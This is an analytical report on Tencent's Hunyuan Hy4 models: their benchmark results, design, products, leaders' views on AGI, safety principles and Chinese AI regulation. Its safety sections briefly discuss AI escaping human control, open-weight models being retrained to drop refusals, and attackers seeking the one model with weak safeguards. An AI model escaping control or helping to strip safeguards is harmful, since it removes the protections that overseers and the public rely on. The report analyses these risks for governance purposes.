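The outside tester Vals AI ranked the same four models differently. Radar Digital's *Tencent Hy4* (2026) reports that Hy4 scored 59.35% on Vals AI's index of practical tasks and came 13th of 33 models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 all did better. Both results could be right, because Tencent had trained Hy4 on tens of thousands of financial tasks and Vals AI tests a wider range of work. Together they suggest that Hy4 is very good at the jobs Tencent trained it for and less good at others. The argument for borrowing still has some force, because on the outside measure DeepSeek's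 open model was better than Tencent's in November 2026, as it had been in February 2025.

Hunyuan has been improving quickly, however. Hy4 preview had scored 53.21% on the same index. Between the preview and the final version, the score on terminal tasks, in which a model works by typing commands, rose from 8.08% to 39.39%.

Tencent now owns its models' weights, but it still gets some of its best ideas from research published by competitors, including DeepSeek. To produce each token, a model consults stored information about the earlier ones. Hy3 stored it with a common method called grouped-query attention. For Hy4 the team considered DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which compresses the information. This gave better answers for the same amount of memory, but needed much more calculation. According to National Business Daily's report of the team's question session, the team solved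 this problem with another DeepSeek invention, sparse attention, which selects only the most relevant earlier tokens. Hy4 preview selects 2,048 of them instead of going through as many as a million. 字母榜's *Hy4Preview，更“姚顺雨”了* (2026) traces other parts of the design to Zhipu, the developer of GLM, and to ByteDance.

### The Reddit session and the missing benchmarks

Yao and his researchers answered questions on Reddit for two hours on 21 November, the day after Tencent released Hy4's weights. Some users asked why Hunyuan had not published results on familiar benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults. The team replied that these tests were old and that scores had reached their ceiling, according to Yicai Global. It said it preferred harder, newer tests such as Agents' Last Exam, used varied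 internal tests and did not train for leaderboards.

The reply is convincing for GPQA Diamond. Hy4 preview's page lists a score of 92.3%, which means the model got about 15 of the 198 questions wrong, too few to separate the leading models. The score also shows that some of Hunyuan's results on the older tests were still being published. 字母榜 reports that Hy4 preview scored 82.9 on the multilingual version of SWE-bench, and Tencent had promoted Hy3 preview's results on another version in April.

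However, old benchmarks also let outsiders compare one generation with the next, which they cannot do when a company changes its tests with every release. Tencent's internal tests are no substitute for them. Hy4 scored 51.4 and the cheaper Hy4 flash 42.1 on WorkIndex, which Tencent built from typical WorkBuddy tasks, but nobody outside the company can check whether the tasks are fair. IntuitionLabs' *Tencent Hy4 Preview* (2026) also notes that Tencent ran the blind test of the preview internally.

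Although Tencent leaves out the common benchmarks, outsiders can still check its progress, because anyone with enough hardware can download the model and run the tests. Vals AI published its Hy4 results on launch day, when the model was available only as a service. A user on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the weights, has posted a test result in which Hy4 preview solved 15 of 77 long terminal tasks. Tencent's choice makes checking slower and leaves others to pay for it, but its habit of publishing weights matters more than which scores it reports.

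The Hy4 team named overthinking as the hardest behaviour to correct in post-training. Because Hy4 is designed for the highest possible intelligence, it often reasons for too long, and Tencent had already warned on the preview's page that the model checked its own work too much. Long reasoning is a problem when chips are scarce, because a model does roughly two calculations per active parameter for each token. A 10,000-token answer from Hy4 takes about 980 trillion calculations. For Hy4 flash, a smaller model with 224 billion parameters, the team first trained it to imitate Hy4's solutions and then used reinforcement learning to shorten its reasoning. According to a Tencent figure reported by 字母榜, this halved the number of tokens per task.

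Another developer asked why Hunyuan had stopped at about 700 billion parameters when ByteDance and Kimi were moving towards three or even five trillion. The team answered that Hy3 and Hy4 had shown that smaller models can beat larger ones at lower cost, and that the next model would be significantly larger. The team did not say whether it could reach the frontier despite limits on advanced chips, only that it was getting the most out of the resources it had.

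硅星人's *姚顺雨在混元的取舍* (2026) asks whether the present size reflects restraint or a shortage of computing power, and concludes that the team's answers cannot settle the question. Yao believes in scale. At a closed talk at Tsinghua three days earlier, he reportedly said that he had once trained a 13-billion-parameter model on examples of ReAct, his method for agents, and the results were so poor that he doubted the idea. He later realised that the model may have been too small. He now favours testing a design at several sizes to see whether its advantage grows or disappears. But a team member admitted on Reddit that they had done few detailed experiments of this kind before training Hy4, and compared the decision to going all in and winning. Lau has warned that export limits may delay the next model, so a similar gamble that failed would be harder for Tencent to recover from.

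### Yuanbao, WorkBuddy and Xiaowei

Tencent reported that Yuanbao had passed 100 million monthly users in early 2026, around the time of its Spring Festival cash giveaway. Alibaba had already announced the same milestone for Qianwen in January, and Chinese media reported that ByteDance's Doubao had more than 100 million daily users at the end of 2025. A monthly count includes people who opened Yuanbao once to collect cash, so it is a poor measure of how many kept using it.

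WorkBuddy is Tencent's stronger product. According to Tencent, it had more than 20 million monthly users in June and more than 10 million daily users by the third quarter. Over 5,000 users were queueing for Hy4 preview on the day of its release. Tencent added servers within three days, but warned that limited high-end computing power might still cause queues and suggested using Hy3 in the meantime. Part of the demand arose because Tencent offered Hy4 preview free on WorkBuddy for two weeks.

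Tencent put Hy4 preview into WorkBuddy, CodeBuddy, Yuanbao and ima, and the final Hy4 followed in at least the first three. By May, Hy3 preview was running in 131 of the company's products. These figures don't show how much the products use Hunyuan compared with other models. WorkBuddy lets users choose their model, so its large token count doesn't measure Hunyuan's popularity. 郑 reports Tencent's claim that the number of users who chose Hy3 preview grew sixfold, but doesn't give the starting number.

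Xiaowei, the assistant inside Weixin, could reach far more people than either. According to the official LinkTime notes, its goal is to give everyone "token freedom", the ability to use AI without worrying about the cost. If Tencent intends to pay for answers to more than a billion people, a small, efficient model of its own matters more than a few extra points on a benchmark. Hy4 flash is the obvious candidate. In a blind test by 85 Tencent employees, it cost 0.26 yuan per task and scored 2.79 out of 4, compared with 2.81 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. But Tencent did not name Xiaowei among the products that received Hy4 preview, so its release announcement does not show which model Weixin's users are talking to.

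## What Tencent's leaders say about AGI, safety and regulation

### Three uses of "AGI"

Ma's fullest statement on artificial general intelligence (AGI) is his signed foreword to *腾讯可持续社会价值报告 2025*, Tencent's report on its social projects, published in July 2026. He writes that companies, society and individuals should use the current window before AGI arrives to prepare and explore. He doesn't say when it will arrive or define it beyond giving its Chinese name. His main concern is who will benefit. He argues that a society in which only 1,000 people can use AI will hardly innovate, while one in which a hundred million or a billion people use it, adapt it and give feedback will keep improving.

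A distorted version of this text is also circulating. On 7 August ifeng carried an item presenting it as a recent internal speech exposed by a social media account. The supposed transcript is the foreword, reworded almost sentence by sentence. In it, Ma speaks of the window before AGI "fully" arrives, which is not what he wrote and suggests he thinks AGI has partly arrived already.

Yao spoke about AGI at Tencent's cloud conference in June. According to Wallstreetcn, he said his personal goal was a long-term organisation in China based on AGI. 钛媒体's *姚顺雨：需要建立长期AGI组织 ，腾讯AI下半场主攻三方向* reports that he said "we" should build one, and that it should improve basic training, turn the technology into useful products and look for new research paradigms. Neither account includes a definition of AGI, but his remarks on method come close to one. He said researchers used to invent a separate method for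 each problem, such as AlphaGo for the board game Go, while pre-training followed by post-training is more like a hammer that works on any nail. The hard part now, he said, is finding good problems. He gave Tencent's many products as a reason for joining.

Tong seemed to take the opposite view at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He said people tend to imagine AI as "one big super system, something like AGI", when in reality many types of models serve different purposes. Tencent's *Unlocking AI for All and Bringing Value Within Reach* (2026) also quotes him as saying that customers want to choose their models and that expensive AI will not spread. Tong also has a commercial reason to make this argument, because his division sells cloud customers access to a range of models.

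The three men mostly mean different things by AGI. Ma means a coming period of history, Yao a research programme, and Tong a single product that he doubts customers need. But they agree more than their wording suggests. Ma writes that Hunyuan should offer a full range of models from large to small, and Yao called AI a "plural game" with room for many products.

Yao and Tong could still come into conflict over resources. If Yao's general method keeps working, one model will do the work of many specialised ones, and Tong's customers will have less reason, apart from price, to choose between them. Tencent is short of chips, and in March 2026 it decided to prioritise Hunyuan and the new AI products, which favours Yao over the cloud business.

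Tencent has also begun to use its models to improve its models. 智东西's *腾讯Hy4开眼了* (2026) describes Hy4 as preparation for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to build better AI systems. Hy4 and Tencent's research agent, Hyra 2.0, improved the pre-training software for a smaller in-house model. This raised training throughput by 20.1%, which shortens a training run by about 17%. The engineering is useful, but it is far from a system that improves itself without people. Tencent admits that Hy4 is still far behind the best closed models on its hardest internal tests, including those on improving models.

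### What Ma, Lau and the executive office mean by safety

In the foreword, Ma calls AI safety "invisible infrastructure". He says Tencent will not violate users' privacy or security, and that AI's risks are often hidden in bias, algorithms or misuse. He compares safety to building a road, which needs guardrails and signs as well as a solid surface.

These are sensible priorities for a company that handles the messages and payments of more than a billion people. But Ma also writes that AI is getting closer to AGI, and he does not discuss the dangers researchers usually associate with AGI, such as systems that escape human control or help people make weapons.

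Lau's foreword to the same report has a more developed argument and does not mention AGI. He argues that a badly designed social project used to do limited harm because it reached few people. When a company builds AI into a large platform, the system copies a wrong definition of the problem everywhere, and more efficient technology spreads the error faster. Lau concludes that the people affected must help define the problem before the system is deployed. He calls this co-design, a word Yao also uses for his work with product teams. Lau adds that AI can match resources to needs but cannot decide whose needs matter most.

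His examples are less convincing. In one, Tencent worked with local earthquake bureaus, public safety bodies and equipment makers to send Weixin's earthquake warnings to classroom screens. Schools in Baiyin and Shenyang held drills with the system around 12 May 2026. It may well save lives, but in Lau's account institutions designed it and pupils practised with it. By his own test, pupils and teachers should have helped to decide what the system was for. His examples are also all social projects, though his argument applies at least as strongly to Weixin's recommendations and to Hunyuan, where a wrong assumption would affect far more people.

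Tencent's executive office discussed human control of AI at LinkTime in November. The official notes list three requirements, which Yicai Global also reports in English: AI must benefit humanity and society, be controlled by people, and strengthen human creativity. The notes do not explain how people would keep control of a very capable system. They also tell staff to hurry because the company's survival is at stake, but do not say which takes priority if speed and control conflict.

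### Does a diversity of AIs make AI safer?

The LinkTime notes also claim that the world needs diverse AI for AI to be safe. This is partly true. If one company had the only powerful model, its mistakes would affect everyone and nobody could easily challenge its decisions. With several developers, users can leave a bad one, and one model can check another's work. If two models each miss 10% of the dangerous faults in a piece of software, and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of the faults will get past both.

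In practice, the two models' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Developers train on much of the same public text and borrow each other's designs, as Hunyuan's team did when it adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention. If both models missed exactly the same cases, the pair would still miss 10%.

Diversity among models increases the risk of deliberate misuse, because an attacker needs only one model that will help. Suppose each model has a 5% chance of lacking adequate safeguards against a certain attack. The attacker's chance of finding help then rises from 5% with one model to about 40% with ten independent models. Open weights add to the problem because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

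Diversity among AI developers protects against concentrated power and, to a lesser extent, against shared errors, but it protects against misuse only if every developer meets a minimum standard. The argument for diversity also suits Tencent, since the notes present it as part of the reason the company invests so heavily. It supports having several developers, but has no bearing on whether Tencent's own models are safe.

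### The Responsible AI Principles

Tencent's most formal statement on the subject is a set of five principles in Tencent's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2025* (2026). Tencent also publishes them on a separate page. In short, they are:

1. AI should always serve humanity.
2. Tencent will keep improving how it manages risks to privacy, data security and fairness, and how it prevents misuse.
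3. It has a system for finding and handling risks during research, deployment and operation, and sets safety "red lines".
4. It tells users what AI can and cannot do.
5. It works with others on technical standards and responsible development.

The third principle matters most for powerful models, but it is incomplete. A red line is useful only if people can tell when a model has crossed it, and the principles don't define the lines. The reprint in the social value report adds no detail.

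The environmental, social and governance (ESG) report describes the process. An AI Technical Committee of technical leads from the business groups coordinates work across the company and assesses the security of AI projects. Staff attack Tencent's systems to find weaknesses (red-teaming). Technical, security, operational and legal teams review a product together before launch, and afterwards Tencent monitors it with automated tools and manual sampling. But the report's AI section contains no capability thresholds or test results for any model, and no information on who can stop a release.

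Tencent's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2024* cites four principles from 2018, under which AI should be comprehensible, controllable, available and reliable. The five new principles do not mention control, although the executive office raised it again at LinkTime. The 2024 report also credits AI Lab with research on whether basic models can be trusted. Tencent closed the lab in March 2026, and the next report, published in April, does not name a successor for that work.

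### Hy4, frontier safety and outside ratings

Several leading AI companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out in advance what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. A framework might commit the company to withhold a model until certain protections are in place if tests show it can give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the American research organisation METR, also lists testing schedules, internal and external oversight, and rules for updating the policy as common features. Tencent does not appear to have published such a framework. Its principles cover some of the same subjects but do not include conditions that would commit it to act.

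When Tencent launched Hy4 on 4 November, it promised to release the model's weights and system cards "in the coming days", with a focus on cybersecurity and biological safety. System cards describe a model's tests, limits and safeguards. TechNode reported that Tencent released the weights on 20 November, but it is not clear whether the company also released the cards.

*Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that Tencent limited the cybersecurity data in Hy4's training to reduce the risk of misuse. This makes sense for an open model because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, but teaching it skills it never learned takes more effort. A determined group could still supply the missing data, and only test results would show how much the restriction achieved.

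In December 2024, Tencent was also among the first companies to sign a safety commitment from China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. Signatories agreed to set up security teams, assess their models' safety, protect data and be more transparent. Tencent calls it the "AI Safety Commitment" in one report and the "AI Security Commitment" in the next, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both. The commitment is voluntary, and Tencent mentions no penalty for breaking it in its account.

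Outside assessments of Tencent's AI safety are scarce. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu from China in its December 2025 index, but not Tencent. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) shows how far Tencent's red lines fall short of what assessors want. It recommends that Google DeepMind, which already has a published framework, make its thresholds measurable.

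The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, tested 15 models in July 2025. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that all came from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and that the academy rated nine as medium risk. It has since begun a new round with the industry alliance. Even if Hunyuan takes part, the public may not learn how it did, because the academy has anonymised most of its results.

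The ratings and certificates that Tencent cites are limited evidence that its AI models are safe. The index company MSCI raised Tencent's overall ESG rating from BBB to A in October 2025, but that rating also covers matters such as carbon emissions and corporate governance. Tencent Cloud is certified under ISO 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI, not whether a particular model is safe. In December 2024 Tencent also received an AI safety qualification from the World Digital Technology Academy and a regional branch of the Cloud Security Alliance. Tencent had helped to write the academy's testing standards a few months earlier, so the qualification is weak evidence of independent approval.

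### Can anyone check the principles?

In January 2019, long before Tencent launched Hunyuan, the investment manager Federated Hermes met the company and encouraged it to cover AI ethics in its next ESG report. Tencent now does so at some length, but readers still cannot tell whether it keeps its promises. It has not disclosed its red lines, so outsiders would not know if it released a model that crossed one.

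Tencent's best defence is that it publishes its models' weights, so outsiders can test Hy4 for dangerous abilities. They cannot examine most leading American models so closely. Tencent can also argue that Hy4 is well behind the best closed models, so it is less likely to create a new danger.

This is a good answer to the complaint about secrecy, but a poor substitute for thresholds. Outsiders get the weights only when it is too late to stop the release, and they cannot see what Tencent tested beforehand or any warnings it overruled. The comparison with better models will also stop helping if Yao's team achieves its goal of catching up with them. Publishing the red lines would do Tencent little harm, because it could say what result would delay a release while keeping the details of dangerous tests private.

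### What Chinese law requires

Tencent must obey Chinese AI rules regardless of its own principles. The most important for Hunyuan are the interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. Under them, a company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and file the model with the cyberspace regulator. This filing, often called registration, works much like a licence in practice because companies wait for it before launching. The measures do not cover research that a company keeps from the public. Tencent says Hunyuan was among the first foundation models to meet the requirements.

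Unlike Tencent's own principles, the assessment sets numerical pass marks. Under the technical requirements of February 2024, which later became a national standard, a developer samples at least 1,000 of the model's answers, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set of questions it should answer. These tests mostly concern content, including politically forbidden material, discrimination and violations of personal rights, so a model could pass them and still be good at finding ways to break into computer systems.

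Official guidance goes further. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers open-source models and catastrophic risks in more detail than the first version and calls for a safety assessment system. But the framework is not a law, and Carnegie notes that the science of measuring these risks is still immature in China and elsewhere.

The labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require Tencent as a developer to put a visible or audible label on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata. As the owner of Weixin, it must also look for AI-generated content that other people post. Tencent says its video service adds a caption when it detects such content without a label.

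| Subject | Legal duty in China | Voluntary promise |
|---|---|---|
| Launching a public AI service | Security assessment and filing with the regulator | Red-teaming and a joint internal review |
| AI-generated content | Visible and hidden labels; platforms must flag unlabelled content | Explaining AI's limits to users |
| Dangerous skills in cybersecurity or biology | Mainly official guidance | Unspecified red lines; less cybersecurity data in Hy4's training |
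| Openness about safety | Filing documents go to the regulator | System cards for Hy4; the 2024 industry commitment |

The law is strictest about a model's public output. People depend much more on Tencent's own promises for protection from the dangers that frontier safety frameworks address.

Ma could formally propose laws as a deputy to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, from 2013 to March 2023. Deputies submit written suggestions, which government departments must answer but need not adopt. In 2019 he called for ethical guidelines for new technologies and faster legal research on AI, data and gene editing. He left five months before the generative AI measures took effect, so he did not make proposals on them as a deputy.

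His public position since then has been cooperative and general. In the 2024 ESG report, he says Tencent is committed to AI that is "safe, ethical and responsibly governed". The social value report, in a passage he did not sign, divides responsibility among self-discipline by developers, legal regulation, public scrutiny and users. It gives developers the first responsibility but does not recommend any particular law. Tencent has more influence over the details through technical standards, such as one it helped write for Shenzhen on aligning models with human values.

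### The Tencent Research Institute

The Tencent Research Institute, directed by Jason Si (Si Xiao), studies the social, economic and legal effects of technology. It is separate from the Tencent laboratories that build models. Si helped present the four principles of 2018 to readers abroad. In January 2024 the institute, Tencent's Zhuque Lab (a security research group) and other partners published a report on the security and ethics of large models. That June the institute started a project that uses science fiction to think about AI's future effects and how to govern them.

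Its recent work is more about jobs and organisations. In May 2026 it held a forum in Hong Kong with the University of Hong Kong's law faculty and released a report on how AI changes teams at work. According to the HKU Faculty of Law's *AI&S (AI & Society) Forum 2026* (2026), Si gave a keynote and WorkBuddy was one of the case studies. The participants reached the uncontroversial conclusion that society should be open, cautious and collaborative, and keep improving its rules.

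The institute reaches academics, lawyers and businesses through events like this. It is less clear whom it advises in private, or how much Ma and Lau rely on it. Its reports are best read as research funded by Tencent, which has an interest in the outcome. They become company policy only when management adopts them. The Responsible AI Principles carry more weight because Tencent issued them in its own name.
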